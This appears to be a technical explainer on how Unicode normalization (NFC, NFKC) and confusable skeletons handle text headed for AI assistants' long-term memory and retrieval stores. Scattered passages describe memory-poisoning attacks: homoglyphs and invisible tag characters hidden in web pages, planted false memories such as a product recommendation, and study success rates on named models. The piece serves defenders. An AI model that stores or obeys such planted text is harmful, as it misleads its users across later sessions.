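# What Unicode normalization and confusable skeletons remove from text bound for AI memory

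## How text reaches an assistant's memory, and what cleaning it can mean

Unicode is the standard that gives each character in the world's writing systems a number so that computers can store and exchange text. It often allows several ways to write what looks like the same word. Unicode normalization is a family of procedures that convert some of those alternatives into one agreed form. A confusable skeleton is a string that software computes from a text to test whether that text looks like another. The Unicode Consortium, the non-profit that maintains the standard, designed both for ordinary jobs such as matching strings and catching look-alike web addresses.

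Unicode normalization and confusable skeletons matter for AI assistants because assistants now store text. An assistant with long-term memory saves facts about its user and brings them back in later conversations. An assistant with a retrieval store searches a collection of saved documents and adds the best matches to the model's prompt. Much of that text comes from web pages, emails and shared files, and strangers wrote a good part of it. It can contain invisible characters and letters that look like other letters.

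The two common normalization forms, NFC and NFKC, leave those invisible characters in place. The full skeleton algorithm has deleted them since Unicode 15.1 in 2023, but it also changes visible letters and digits, so its output is unsuitable for storage. A program that uses only the algorithm's table of look-alikes leaves the invisible characters in too. Deleting them from text that an assistant will keep therefore takes a separate step. None of these steps checks whether the visible words are true or safe.

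### Code points, glyphs and bytes

Unicode gives each character a number called its code point, written as "U+" followed by hexadecimal digits, so the capital letter A is U+0041. There are 1,114,112 possible code points. Version 18.0 of the standard, released in September 2026, encodes 172,808 characters, according to the Unicode Consortium's blog post *ICU 79 Released* (2026).

A glyph is the shape that appears on screen or paper. The technical introduction on the Unicode Consortium's page *The Unicode Standard* gives the example of a typed T. The word processor stores the code point U+0054, and the display software uses that number to look up a picture of a T. Fonts supply the pictures, and the standard defines only the numbers and their meanings. So a person checking a note sees glyphs, while the software that saves and searches it works on code points.

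What a reader sees can differ from the stored code points even when no attacker is involved. In most fonts, Latin o, Cyrillic о and Greek omicron look the same or nearly the same. *General Structure*, a chapter of the Unicode Standard, explains that the Unicode Consortium kept them separate because they belong to different scripts and many older encodings already distinguished them. Characters that look the same are called homoglyphs. The standard also contains format characters, which are invisible but affect neighbouring characters, for instance by changing the direction of Arabic or Hebrew text.

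Take an invented tile supplier called Pavé. An assistant that works for a small building firm opens the supplier's web page and proposes to remember this:

> Pavé sells tile by the m². Pay within 14 days.

Nothing looks odd. But suppose that whoever wrote the page entered the name as six code points, where a reader counts four letters:

| Code point | Unicode name | What a reader sees | Bytes in UTF-8 |
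|---|---|---|---|
| U+0050 | Latin capital letter P | P | 1 |
| U+0430 | Cyrillic small letter a | a | 2 |
| U+200B | zero width space | nothing | 3 |
| U+0076 | Latin small letter v | v | 1 |
| U+0065 | Latin small letter e | e | 1 |
| U+0301 | combining acute accent | an accent over the e | 2 |

Someone who types the name on a French keyboard normally produces the four code points U+0050, U+0061, U+0076 and U+00E9, the last of which represents é on its own. UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, turns each code point into one to four bytes. The typed name takes five bytes and the name from the page takes ten. They look the same on most screens, but they don't match in a byte-by-byte comparison.

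The ² in the note is a single character, U+00B2, not an ordinary 2 formatted as a superscript. A reader sees the note end at "days", but a run of tag characters follows the last full stop. These are invisible code points in the range U+E0000 to U+E007F, most of which mirror ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation.

### The path from a web page to a prompt

First, an extractor removes a web page's markup and keeps the text. It also has to decode character references, which HTML uses to write characters in ASCII, such as `&#x301;` for the acute accent. *Normalization*, the Unicode Consortium's FAQ page on the subject, points out that ASCII text never changes under any normalization form, so a string with an undecoded reference already counts as normalized. If a cleaner runs before decoding, it leaves the reference unchanged, and the accent, or a more harmful character,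 appears afterwards.

Extraction also limits what character-level cleaning can achieve. If a page hides a sentence in white letters on a white background, the extractor may return it as ordinary letters, and nothing about the characters then distinguishes it from the rest of the text.

Next, something decides what to save. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, a study of attacks on assistants' memories, distinguish two designs. In one, the model that talks to the user calls a memory tool itself, as in ChatGPT. In the other, a separate memory manager such as Mem0 observes the conversation and chooses what to keep. Either way they write the update as

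M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

where M is the bank of existing memories, U is the user's input together with any attached document, and W is the memory writer. The new bank M′ is the old one plus whatever the writer adds.

W need not copy its input exactly. According to *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026), memory writers may summarize, filter, compress or rewrite their input, so the meaning can persist when the wording does not. The Pavé note might end up as "The user's tile supplier expects payment in two weeks", with the Cyrillic letter and the tag characters gone. A retrieval store more often keeps passages as the extractor delivered them, so odd code points have a good chance of surviving. A memory that rewrites its input still needs cleaning, because a writer model that can interpret tag characters could spell out their content in plain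 letters, and a filter that checks only the finished memory would then find nothing wrong. It is safer to clean the text before the writer receives it, then check the candidate entry, which is the text the writer proposes to save.

The stored copy is the version that the system saves. Software then indexes it, usually in one or both of two ways. For similarity search, an embedding model converts the entry into a long list of numbers, and texts with related meanings tend to get similar lists. The system converts a later question in the same way and compares the two lists, commonly by cosine similarity. This is the sum of the products of matching numbers, divided by the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors, and it equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction. A keyword index records, for each word, the entries that contain it. If the firm's bookkeeper searches for "Pavé" with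 a normal keyboard, a keyword index that does no folding will miss the note, because it treats the six-code-point name as a different word.

In a later conversation, the system retrieves entries and puts them into the model's prompt. Pulipaka and colleagues write the answer as y = G(U′, R(U′, M′)), where the retrieval mechanism R picks memories from M′ that suit the new input U′, and the model G generates a reply from both. Any code points in the stored copy go into that prompt unless a later step strips them, and nobody checks the web page again.

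A bad entry in memory matters more than a bad page read once because it can influence every later conversation that retrieves it. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) gives an example from Google's Gemini, whose long-term memory is called "Saved Info". A saved item that instructs the assistant to recommend a particular Kickstarter project would act across independent sessions, without the attacker having to return. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four channels by which agents write to memory, so a filter on the web-page extractor alone probably leaves other ways in. It also finds that agents designed to write and retrieve more aggressively were easier to exploit.

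### Three aims that share the word "cleaning"

A developer who says that an assistant "sanitizes Unicode" may mean that it makes equivalent spellings identical, replaces disguised letters with plain ones, or removes text that a person cannot see. The Pavé note needs all three, and each requires a different operation.

The character é can be written as a single code point, U+00E9, or as an e followed by a combining accent, U+0065 and U+0301. Unicode calls such sequences canonically equivalent, and the Unicode Consortium says programs should always compare them as equal. NFC (Normalization Form C) rewrites canonically equivalent text in one spelling, using single code points where they exist. In the note, it replaces U+0065 and U+0301 with U+00E9. It changes nothing else, so the Cyrillic letter, the zero width space, the ² and the tag characters all stay. The Consortium recommends NFC for general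 text. Most text on the web is already in that form, so applying it rarely changes anything.

**Disguised letters.** NFKC, in which the K stands for compatibility, does what NFC does and also replaces variant forms of a character with the plain one, so "m²" becomes "m2". It does not change the Cyrillic а, which is a separate letter and not a variant of the Latin one. The Unicode Consortium prefers NFKC for identifiers such as user names, where loose matching is useful. Its *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text, because it may remove distinctions that matter to the meaning. "m2" is still readable, but a quantity written as 10² would become 102.

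The skeleton does connect Cyrillic а with Latin a. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (UTS #39, 2025) defines it as a way to test whether two strings look alike, and the stock example is "paypal" with a Cyrillic letter inside. The typed Pavé and the Pavé from the web page have the same skeleton, so a program that compares skeletons will detect that the page's name imitates the real one. The skeleton is useless as replacement text. In one of the Consortium's worked examples, the digit 1 becomes a small letter l, which would turn the payment term "14 days" into "l4 days". The Consortium likens the skeleton to a hashcode, an intermediate value for comparison only, and rules out using the mappings to normalize identifiers.

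These details follow version 17.0 of UTS #39. The steps have probably not changed in version 18.0, since the Unicode Consortium's notice for that revision, *Proposed Update UTS #39, Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), mentions only a clarified term and the removal of some outdated text.

Neither NFC nor NFKC was meant to remove invisible text. The skeleton algorithm does delete every default-ignorable character, a class that Unicode says software should display as nothing when it does not support them. This makes sense when comparing appearance, since a character with no visible effect should not make two look-alike names count as different. But the algorithm deletes these characters only from the comparison key, a temporary string, so the stored copy keeps its zero width space and tag characters until someone deletes them there. Deleting all invisible characters from the stored copy would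 cause misspellings in Persian and several South Asian languages, which need some of them.

When the Unicode Consortium announced version 18.0, it noted research showing that attackers can use sequences of variation selectors against modern AI applications. Variation selectors are invisible characters that request a particular form of the character before them. The Consortium added recommendations for making improper uses of these characters visible.

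The distinction is useful when someone else has done the cleaning. A reviewer who reads "we apply NFKC to all input" can conclude that the accent and the ² in the Pavé note have changed, but not that the Cyrillic letter, the zero width space or the tag characters are gone.

None of these operations changes the meaning of the text that remains. If Pavé's real terms were 30 days and the page were a forgery, every one of them would still pass "Pay within 14 days" along, or at worst misspell it. This is a serious limit, because attacks on memory can work through wording alone. Pulipaka and colleagues looked for a reusable instruction pattern that would make an assistant save a false fact about its user. One model proposed versions and another criticised those that failed. They tested the result on 700 pairs of a document and a false memory, and counted a success only if the saved memory matched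 the intended meaning. The success rate reached 99.8% on GPT-5.5 and 95% on Kimi-K2.6, but it varied widely between models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved the false memory in only 15 of the 200 cases that aimed at the assistant's actions. One of their examples of a planted memory is "the user prefers Brand X drinks". NFC, NFKC and filters for invisible characters would all leave that sentence unchanged if it were typed in plain ASCII.

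## Making equivalent spellings identical with NFC

NFC replaces a sequence of code points only with a canonically equivalent one, which should always look and behave the same. The two spellings of é in the Pavé note are equivalent in this way. The Unicode Consortium's annex *Unicode Normalization Forms* (UAX #15) gives four kinds of example. Ç is equivalent to C plus a combining cedilla. A letter with one mark above it and one below is equivalent to the same letter with the marks in the other order. A Korean syllable block is equivalent to the sequence of letters inside it. Some characters duplicate others, as the ohm sign duplicates the Greek capital omega.

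### The algorithm

One algorithm produces all four normalization forms. It splits every character into its parts, puts the combining marks in a fixed order and, for NFC and NFKC, rejoins the parts.

| Form | Mappings it uses for splitting | Joins the parts again |
|---|---|---|
| NFD | canonical | no |
| NFC | canonical | yes |
| NFKD | canonical and compatibility | no |
| NFKC | canonical and compatibility | yes |

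The mappings come from UnicodeData.txt, a plain text file with a line of data for almost every character. *Equivalence, Mapping, and Normalization* (Dürst, 2020) explains that the sixth field on the line holds the mapping, and that a label in angle brackets marks a compatibility mapping. The field for é is `0065 0301`, with no label, so the mapping is canonical. The field for ² is `<super> 0032`, so NFC ignores that mapping. The software keeps splitting until no part can be split further. For example, Ṝ splits into Ṛ and a macron (the bar on top), and Ṛ then splits into R and a dot below. Unicode's more than 10,000 Korean syllables follow an arithmetic rule and need no table.

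Reordering depends on a second number in the file, the Canonical_Combining_Class or ccc. It is zero for letters, digits and most other characters. Ordinary marks that sit above a letter have 230, ordinary marks below it have 220, and the cedilla has 202. The software swaps two neighbouring characters A and B whenever

ccc(A) > ccc(B) > 0

and repeats this until no such pair remains. Two ordinary marks above the same letter have the same number, so they never swap. That is the right result, because a reader can see which of them is on top. Dürst works through an s with four marks, two of them above the letter. Someone could enter the four marks in 24 different orders, and reordering reduces these to two, one for each arrangement of the upper pair.

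NFD and NFKD stop there. For NFC and NFKC, the software then goes through the string from left to right, pairing each character with the nearest earlier starter, a character whose ccc is zero. If Unicode has a single character equivalent to the pair, the software replaces the starter with it and deletes the later character. The two need not be adjacent. In an example from the Unicode Consortium's formal definition, a z is followed by three other marks and then an acute accent, and the accent still combines with the z to make ź. A mark between them whose ccc is equal to or higher than the accent's would prevent this.

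With a combining accent, "café" is U+0063 U+0061 U+0066 U+0065 U+0301. Decomposition changes nothing because none of these code points splits further. Reordering changes nothing either, because the accent has a ccc of 230 but the e before it has a ccc of 0. Composition then combines the accent with its nearest starter, the e, into the equivalent U+00E9, giving U+0063 U+0061 U+0066 U+00E9. If the input already contains U+00E9, decomposition splits it and composition joins it again, so the output is the same.

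UAX #15 also gives the example of a q with a dot above and a dot below. One person might enter the dot above first (U+0071 U+0307 U+0323) and another the dot below first (U+0071 U+0323 U+0307). Normalization puts the dot below first in both versions because its combining class is 220 and the dot above's is 230. Unicode has no single character for a q with either dot, so the joining step changes nothing and both versions end as U+0071 U+0323 U+0307. Text in NFC can therefore contain combining marks, and a test that treats every combining mark as a sign of unnormalized text will wrongly flag some text that is already in NFC.

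NFC output can look odd in a log. For example, ḋ (U+1E0B, d with a dot above) followed by a combining dot below becomes ḍ (U+1E0D, d with a dot below) followed by a combining dot above. Both code points have changed, but the text should look the same on screen.

A few characters split and never rejoin, because the Consortium excludes them from the joining step. The Devanagari letter qa, U+0958, always becomes U+0915 U+093C, even in NFC. NFC therefore occasionally makes text longer, by up to a factor of three, so a memory field with a length limit needs its length check after normalization.

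### Characters that NFC replaces outright

Some characters have a canonical mapping to one other character. Unicode calls them singletons. The splitting step replaces them and the joining step never restores them, so they cannot survive any of the four forms. These are the ones most likely to turn up in an assistant's documents:

| Character | Code point | Sixth field in UnicodeData.txt | Replacement |
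|---|---|---|---|
| Ohm sign | U+2126 | `03A9` | Greek capital omega |
| Angstrom sign | U+212B | `00C5` | Latin capital A with ring |
| Kelvin sign | U+212A | `004B` | Latin capital K |
| Greek question mark | U+037E | `003B` | semicolon |
| CJK compatibility ideograph F914 | U+F914 | `6A02` | the ordinary ideograph 樂 |

The first three changes mostly help a memory store. If two data sheets write the same resistance, one with the ohm sign and one with omega, one query can then find both. But in "µΩ", NFC replaces the ohm sign and leaves the micro sign µ, which has only a compatibility mapping.

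NFC turns the kelvin sign into an ASCII K and the Greek question mark into an ASCII semicolon. A filter that looks for semicolons before normalization will miss the Greek question mark, so rules about particular characters should run on normalized text.

The last row is one example of the CJK (Chinese, Japanese and Korean) compatibility ideographs, a large group of duplicate or slightly different Chinese characters that Unicode took over from older East Asian standards. One Korean standard listed 樂 several times because it has several pronunciations. Other entries record small differences in shape. NFC replaces these characters because their mappings are canonical, although their name suggests that only NFKC would affect them. Lunde (2012), in *Stabilizing CJK Compatibility Ideographs through the use of Standardized Variants*, counted 1,002 of them as of Unicode 6.1 and noted that no normalization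 form preserves the distinctions they were meant to convey. Twelve characters in the same block are ordinary ideographs with no mapping, so it is better to check the data file than to go by the block's name.

NFC probably does its most serious damage when a client writes a family name with an unusual form of a character. The stored copy may show the usual form, with no record of the change. The Unicode Consortium now represents these differences in shape with the ordinary ideograph followed by a variation selector. NFC keeps that sequence, but a cleaner that deletes every invisible character removes the selector.

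Reordering can also cause trouble in Biblical Hebrew, where the visual order of marks sometimes matters. The Unicode Consortium does not claim that its order is linguistically correct for every script, only that equivalent strings end up in the same order, and it expects display software to draw equivalent orders alike. To preserve a particular order, a writer can insert U+034F, the combining grapheme joiner, an invisible character with a ccc of zero that stops marks from moving past it.

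### What NFC leaves alone

NFC never changes text that consists only of Latin-1 characters, the first 256 code points, which include ASCII and cover most Western European languages. It therefore keeps ², µ, the no-break space and the soft hyphen, an invisible character that marks where a word may break at the end of a line.

NFC also leaves full-width letters, the ﬃ ligature and the single-character Roman numeral Ⅳ unchanged, because they have compatibility mappings, which NFKC applies and NFC does not. Homoglyphs such as Cyrillic а stay because they have no mapping. Zero-width characters, tag characters and bidirectional controls have neither a mapping nor a ccc above zero, so NFC does not replace or move them.

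An invisible character can stop NFC from combining a letter with its accent. If a zero width space sits between the e and the accent of "café", the accent's nearest starter is the zero width space. Unicode has no character that combines those two, so the accent stays separate. If a later step deletes the zero width space, the text needs normalizing again.

In the Pavé note, NFC turns the supplier's name into U+0050 U+0430 U+200B U+0076 U+00E9, shortening it from six code points to five and from ten bytes to nine. It still does not match the five bytes that the bookkeeper types.

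### What a store can rely on

The main guarantee of NFC is that two strings have identical normalized forms if and only if they are canonically equivalent. NFC is also idempotent, meaning that applying it a second time changes nothing, so a service can normalize an entry without knowing whether an earlier service already did.

A memory may last for years while the software around it changes, so results also have to hold across versions of Unicode. The Unicode Consortium fixed the set of joinable pairs as of version 3.1 in 2001, and the edition of UAX #15 for Unicode 18.0, dated August 2026, keeps that rule. In its example, even if Unicode added a single character for Q with a caron (the small v-shaped accent), NFC would still produce Q followed by a combining caron, because otherwise old text containing that sequence would stop being normalized. The Consortium permits a new joining pair only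 if one of its parts is a new character, and it discourages even that.

Since Unicode 4.1, a string normalizes to the same result in every version that assigns all of its characters. An older library passes newer characters through unchanged, while a newer library might split or reorder them. UAX #15 defines a stricter procedure, the Normalization Process for Stabilized Strings, which stops with an error at any unassigned code point. That seems harsh for a memory that should accept emoji newer than its library. A milder option is to record the Unicode version with each entry and normalize old entries again after an upgrade.

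Upgrades to a new Unicode version also need testing. Unicode 16.0 added characters in three scripts (Kirat Rai, Tulu-Tigalari and Gurung Khema) that can stand in NFC text on their own but change when certain characters come before them, which no earlier character did. The algorithm did not change, but fast implementations that took shortcuts may get these cases wrong. The Consortium publishes a file of test cases, NormalizationTest.txt, and a normalizer must reproduce its results to conform to the standard.

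Every substring of an NFC string is also in NFC, so a retrieval system that normalizes a document and then divides it into passages does not have to normalize each passage. A cut can still separate a q from its combining dots, leaving a passage that begins with a stray mark. This cannot happen to é, because NFC encodes the letter and its accent as one code point.

Joining two strings that are in NFC can produce one that is not. The letter a is in NFC, and so is a string that begins with a combining circumflex, but joined they are not, because the NFC form is the single character â. The software can repair this by normalizing only the few characters around the join. Dürst points out that ≮ is canonically equivalent to a less-than sign followed by a combining slash, and ≯ is equivalent to a greater-than sign followed by the same slash. If an entry began with that slash and the assistant placed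 it directly after a markup tag, normalizing the assembled prompt would merge the slash with the tag's closing > into ≯. It is safer to normalize the entry by itself, before adding markup around it, and to reject an entry that starts with a combining mark.

Very long runs of marks are a separate hazard because the software must read the whole run before it knows the order. UAX #15 gives the example of a digit 2 followed by 10,000 umlauts, a dot below and a digit 3. The dot has to move ahead of the umlauts, so the software must read all 10,003 characters before it can output the result. The annex's Stream-Safe Text Format allows at most 30 marks in a row and breaks up longer runs by inserting U+034F. Ordinary text never reaches the limit. If a reviewer finds U+034F in cleaned text, the cleaner itself may have put it there.

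### Why NFC suits the stored copy

According to UAX #15, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, recommends NFC for all content to avoid interoperability problems. Programs may treat equivalent but different sequences as different text, and using one agreed spelling prevents this. The XML 1.0 standard makes the same recommendation.

NFD would also give equivalent spellings a single form, and Dürst calls it straightforward and fast. But most existing text is not in NFD, so a store that adopted it would have to rewrite nearly every accented word it received. NFC is close to what people already publish. Dürst thinks it is in some ways too close, and observes that authors therefore have little reason to normalize, so some unnormalized text remains in circulation. An assistant that reads shared folders is likely to find such text in file names, because Apple's older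 file system stored them in a variant of NFD and the Finder on a Mac still decomposes them.

Normalizing to NFC takes little computation. The Unicode data files assign each code point an NFC_Quick_Check value of yes, no or maybe. "No" means that the character cannot occur in NFC, and "maybe" means that it depends on the neighbours, as it does for many combining accents. Software checks these values and the order of the marks in one pass, which gives a definite answer for most strings, and runs the full algorithm only on the rest. The check covers only spelling, so a string of tag characters passes, and being in NFC is no evidence that an entry is free of hidden text.

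NFC helps stores find exact duplicates, which they often detect by computing a hash, a short fixed-length value that depends on every byte of the text. "café" takes five bytes in UTF-8 with the single é and six with the combining accent, so the two spellings have different hashes and the store keeps both. After NFC, both spellings have the same bytes and the same hash. Exact search also improves if the software normalizes the query as well as the stored entries. If it normalizes only the entries, a search for "café" pasted from a Mac file name that uses the combining accent will find nothing.

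NFC does not make "Café" match "café" or "cafe". To ignore case, a store can also lowercase the comparison key and leave the stored copy unchanged. Dürst warns that two operations can each be idempotent but not when combined, and he gives normalization and case mapping as an example. Software that builds such a key should repeat both operations until the result stops changing.

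## Deciding whether to fold compatibility characters with NFKC

NFC leaves the ² in the Pavé note unchanged because the character's mapping in UnicodeData.txt is labelled `<super>`. NFKC applies labelled mappings as well as canonical ones, so it reduces thousands of variant letters, digits and symbols to plain ones. This helps a filter or search index recognise words written with unusual characters, but it also turns 10⁵ into 105.

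### How compatibility decomposition works

The Unicode Consortium calls two characters or sequences compatibility equivalent if they represent the same abstract character but may look or behave differently. Every canonically equivalent pair is also compatibility equivalent.

Both canonical and compatibility mappings apply to ẛ (U+1E9B), an old-fashioned long s with a dot above. The canonical mapping splits it into ſ (U+017F) and a combining dot (U+0307), which NFC then rejoins. NFKC also applies the compatibility mapping from ſ to the ordinary s, then joins the s and the dot into ṡ (U+1E61).

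The joining step uses canonical mappings only, so the folding runs in one direction. NFKC changes "oﬃce", with a single ligature character in the middle, to "office", and it never does the reverse. Applying NFC afterwards does not bring the ligature back:

toNFC(toNFKC(x)) = toNFKC(toNFC(x)) = toNFKC(x)

A single NFKC step anywhere between the web page and the store folds the compatibility characters, even if every other component uses NFC. A reviewer who finds NFC in the storage code therefore still has to check the extractor and the libraries it calls.

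### The classes of characters that NFKC folds

Dürst lists sixteen labels in UnicodeData.txt, each marking a kind of variation. These are the ones that an assistant is most likely to meet:

| Class | Label | Example | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-width letter | `<wide>` | ａ U+FF41 | a |
| Half-width katakana | `<narrow>` | ｶ U+FF76 | カ U+30AB |
| Mathematical bold | `<font>` | 𝐚 U+1D41A | a |
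| Circled letter | `<circle>` | ⓐ U+24D0 | a |
| Ligature | `<compat>` | ﬃ U+FB03 | ffi |
| Superscript | `<super>` | ⁵ U+2075 | 5 |
| Subscript | `<sub>` | ₂ U+2082 | 2 |
| Fraction | `<fraction>` | ½ U+00BD | 1⁄2 (U+0031 U+2044 U+0032) |
| Roman numeral | `<compat>` | Ⅳ U+2163 | IV |
| Squared unit | `<square>` | ㎏ U+338F | kg |
| No-break space | `<noBreak>` | U+00A0 | ordinary space |
| Em space | `<compat>` | U+2003 | ordinary space |
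| Arabic initial form | `<initial>` | ﻋ U+FECB | ع U+0639 |

Full-width letters come from East Asian typesetting, where a Latin letter may be as wide as a Chinese character. The 94 characters from U+FF01 to U+FF5E are in the same order as the ASCII characters from the exclamation mark to the tilde, so each one maps to the code point 0xFEE0 below it.

Half-width katakana are narrow Japanese syllable signs that Unicode inherited from older computer systems. In this form, the mark that turns *ka* into *ga* is a separate character. The Unicode Consortium compares five ways of encoding *ga*, some of which mix half-width and normal parts. NFC reduces the five to four different strings, while NFKC reduces them to one.

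Unicode's mathematical alphabets distinguish a bold 𝐱 from a plain x in formulas. People also use them to write bold or italic text on social media sites that don't offer formatting.

Arabic letters change shape according to their position in a word. Normal text stores one code point per letter and leaves the shape to the display software, but Unicode also has separate characters for the shapes, called presentation forms, and some PDF extractors return them. NFKC converts all four forms of the letter ain, U+FEC9 to U+FECC, to U+0639. Folding does little harm here, and without it a search typed on an Arabic keyboard would miss the extracted text.

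NFKC turns special spaces into ordinary ones, so they lose only their width or their ability to prevent a line break. The zero width space has no mapping, so NFKC leaves it unchanged.

The labels do not form a consistent system. Dürst points out that ④ (U+2463) folds to 4, while ➃ (U+2783), which looks much the same, has no mapping. Readers can check individual characters in the charts described in the Unicode Consortium's *About Normalization Charts*. These show the characters that differ from at least one of their normalization forms, except for a range of Korean syllables that the Consortium omits to keep the chart manageable.

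### What a filter and a search index gain

Suppose that the building firm does not want its assistant to remember credentials. It puts "password" on a deny-list, and a filter holds back any candidate entry that contains a word on the list. The filter compares code points, so without folding it catches only the first of these spellings:

| Spelling in the entry | First two code points | After NFKC | Does the filter catch it then? |
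|---|---|---|---|
| password | U+0070 U+0061 | password | yes |
| 𝐩𝐚𝐬𝐬𝐰𝐨𝐫𝐝 (mathematical bold) | U+1D429 U+1D41A | password | yes |
| ｐａｓｓｗｏｒｄ (full-width) | U+FF50 U+FF41 | password | yes |
| ⓟⓐⓢⓢⓦⓞⓡⓓ (circled) | U+24DF U+24D0 | password | yes |
| pаssword (Cyrillic а) | U+0070 U+0430 | unchanged | no |
| ᴘᴀꜱꜱᴡᴏʀᴅ (phonetic small capitals) | U+1D18 U+1D00 | unchanged | no |

An eight-letter word spelled in Unicode's mathematical bold letters takes 32 bytes in UTF-8, and NFKC folds it to eight bytes of ASCII. The writer may have used bold only for emphasis, so folding is useful even when nobody is trying to evade anything.

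Folding also helps search. Text from a PDF may contain "eﬃciency" with the ligature U+FB03, and a keyword index without folding will not return it for "efficiency". Square metres may appear in a supplier's price list as ㎡ (U+33A1), m² or m2, and NFKC reduces all three to m2. Japanese invoices often have full-width digits, which a bookkeeper is unlikely to type into a search box.

NFKC also helps keep names distinct. Dürst describes a real weakness in a service whose software did not fully normalize user names. An attacker could register ᴮᴵᴳᴮᴵᴿᴰ in superscript capitals, ask for a password reset and take over the account bigbird. The software's first pass turned the superscript name into BIGBIRD, and only a second pass turned that into bigbird, so two parts of the service could match the name to different accounts. An assistant that files memories under a person's name could confuse two people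 in the same way if its software folds each name only once.

### Where the folding stops

NFKC folds a character only if UnicodeData.txt has a mapping for it, and a character doesn't get a mapping just because it looks like another. Latin K, Greek Κ and Cyrillic К look alike in most fonts, but Dürst classes them as similar letters from different scripts, not as compatibility equivalents. Cherokee Ꭺ (U+13AA) resembles Latin A and has no mapping either, so NFKC leaves all of these letters unchanged. Catching them requires the confusables table, which maps some characters differently from NFKC.

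Phonetic small capitals are easy to mistake for styled Latin letters, but NFKC doesn't fold them. It maps superscript ᴮ (U+1D2E) to B but leaves the small capital ʙ (U+0299) unchanged, because Unicode treats ʙ as a separate letter, so it folds ᴮᴵᴳᴮᴵᴿᴰ but not ʙɪɢʙɪʀᴅ. NFKC also leaves white letters on black discs, such as 🅐 (U+1F150), unchanged, although it folds plain circled letters.

Folding a styled character can also produce a homoglyph. The mathematical bold capital alpha, 𝚨 (U+1D6A8), looks like a bold Latin A, but NFKC turns it into the Greek capital alpha, U+0391. NFKC also turns the micro sign µ, which NFC leaves unchanged, into the Greek letter mu. Text that looks Latin after NFKC may therefore still contain letters from other scripts.

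NFKC does not convert text to ASCII, though some developers expect it to. It keeps the accent on é and leaves æ, ß, curly quotation marks and the en dash unchanged.

### What folding does to a realistic entry

Imagine a veterinary practice whose assistant proposes to remember this note about a patient:

> Bella: 2½ tablets a day. Penicillin: 10⁵ units. Gauze: x² cm², where x is the width of the wound in cm.

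NFKC turns it into this:

> Bella: 21⁄2 tablets a day. Penicillin: 105 units. Gauze: x2 cm2, where x is the width of the wound in cm.

NFKC changes ½ to the digit 1, a fraction slash (U+2044) and the digit 2. A dose of 2½ tablets therefore becomes 21⁄2, which is twenty-one halves, or 10.5 tablets, more than four times the dose. NFKC also turns the superscript in 10⁵ into an ordinary digit, so 100,000 units of penicillin become 105. After folding, "x2" could mean x squared, twice x or the name of a second variable.

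A model that later retrieves this entry sees only the folded text. It might interpret x2 as x squared, because "cm2", a common plain spelling of square centimetres, is beside it. It might also identify 21⁄2 tablets as a strange dose. But "105 units" looks like an ordinary quantity, so neither the model nor a person inspecting the memory has reason to doubt it. Dürst illustrates the problem with 2³, which equals 8 but is compatibility equivalent to 23.

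Programs that fold text with their own tables have the same problem. The US National Library of Medicine's *Unicode core norm* documents a tool that converts medical terms to ASCII, and in its test cases "2½ hours" becomes "21/2 hours". Another option, in the Library's *Strip or map Unicode*, drops the fraction and returns "2 hours". The Library's *Normalize Unicode to ASCII* describes the aim as preserving the meaning of the original character. Replacing ½ with 1/2 does that when the character stands alone, but a table that maps one character at a time cannot account for a neighbouring digit.

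NFKC maps the superscript minus sign to a mathematical minus, so 10⁻³ becomes 10−3, which looks like a subtraction. Footnote markers also merge with whatever precedes them, so "sales rose to 105³", where the 3 points to a note, becomes "sales rose to 1053".

NFKC also damages text other than numbers. People sometimes type the free-standing acute accent ´ (U+00B4) as an apostrophe. NFKC maps it to a space followed by a combining accent, which splits "don´t" into two words. NFKC also turns the trademark sign into the letters TM, attached to the product's name. In Chinese text, it replaces the full-width comma and question mark with ASCII ones but keeps the full stop 。, so a paragraph ends up with both styles.

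NFKC causes more trouble in Thai, where it splits the common vowel ำ (U+0E33) into two characters, U+0E4D and U+0E32. In น้ำ, the word for water, a tone mark sits between the consonant and this vowel. After NFKC, the tone mark comes right before U+0E4D, an order that some fonts draw badly. A keyword search for the word as people normally type it also fails unless the software folds the query too.

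Because of these losses, the Unicode Consortium warns that the K forms "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", and the August 2026 edition for Unicode 18.0 keeps that warning unchanged. The Consortium compares these forms to converting text to upper or lower case, which helps to identify a word but alters the text. It also notes that some mathematical notation uses these variants to distinguish meanings. A textbook may use ℝ for the set of real numbers and R for a radius, and NFKC converts both to R. Memory entries are arbitrary text in the Consortium's sense, because nobody controls what they contain.

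One fix is to rewrite the risky characters before folding, so that 10⁵ becomes 10^5 and 2½ becomes 2 1/2. Dürst's general strategy allows such adjustments before normalization. These rewrites need rules about context, because putting a caret before every superscript digit would also turn the footnote marker in "105³" into an exponent.

### New punctuation and longer text

NFKC can create punctuation that was not in the input. This matters because many systems use ASCII punctuation to separate instructions, code and data:

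| Result of NFKC | Characters that produce it |
|---|---|
| `<` and `>` | ＜ U+FF1C, ＞ U+FF1E, ﹤ U+FE64, ﹥ U+FE65 |
| `{` and `}` | ｛ U+FF5B, ｝ U+FF5D, ﹛ U+FE5B, ﹜ U+FE5C, ︷ U+FE37, ︸ U+FE38 |
| `[` and `]` | ［ U+FF3B, ］ U+FF3D, ﹇ U+FE47, ﹈ U+FE48 |
| straight quotation marks | ＂ U+FF02, ＇ U+FF07 |
| `&` | ＆ U+FF06, ﹠ U+FE60 |
| `#` | ＃ U+FF03, ﹟ U+FE5F |
| `@` | ＠ U+FF20, ﹫ U+FE6B |
| `:` | ： U+FF1A, ﹕ U+FE55, ︓ U+FE13 |
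| `;` | ； U+FF1B, ﹔ U+FE54, ︔ U+FE14 |
| `=` | ＝ U+FF1D, ﹦ U+FE66, ⁼ U+207C, ₌ U+208C |
| slash | ／ U+FF0F, and inside ℀ U+2100, ℁ U+2101, ℅ U+2105, ℆ U+2106 |
| backslash | ＼ U+FF3C, ﹨ U+FE68 |
| backtick | ｀ U+FF40 |
| vertical bar | ｜ U+FF5C |
| one, two or three full stops | ． U+FF0E or ․ U+2024, ‥ U+2025, … U+2026 |

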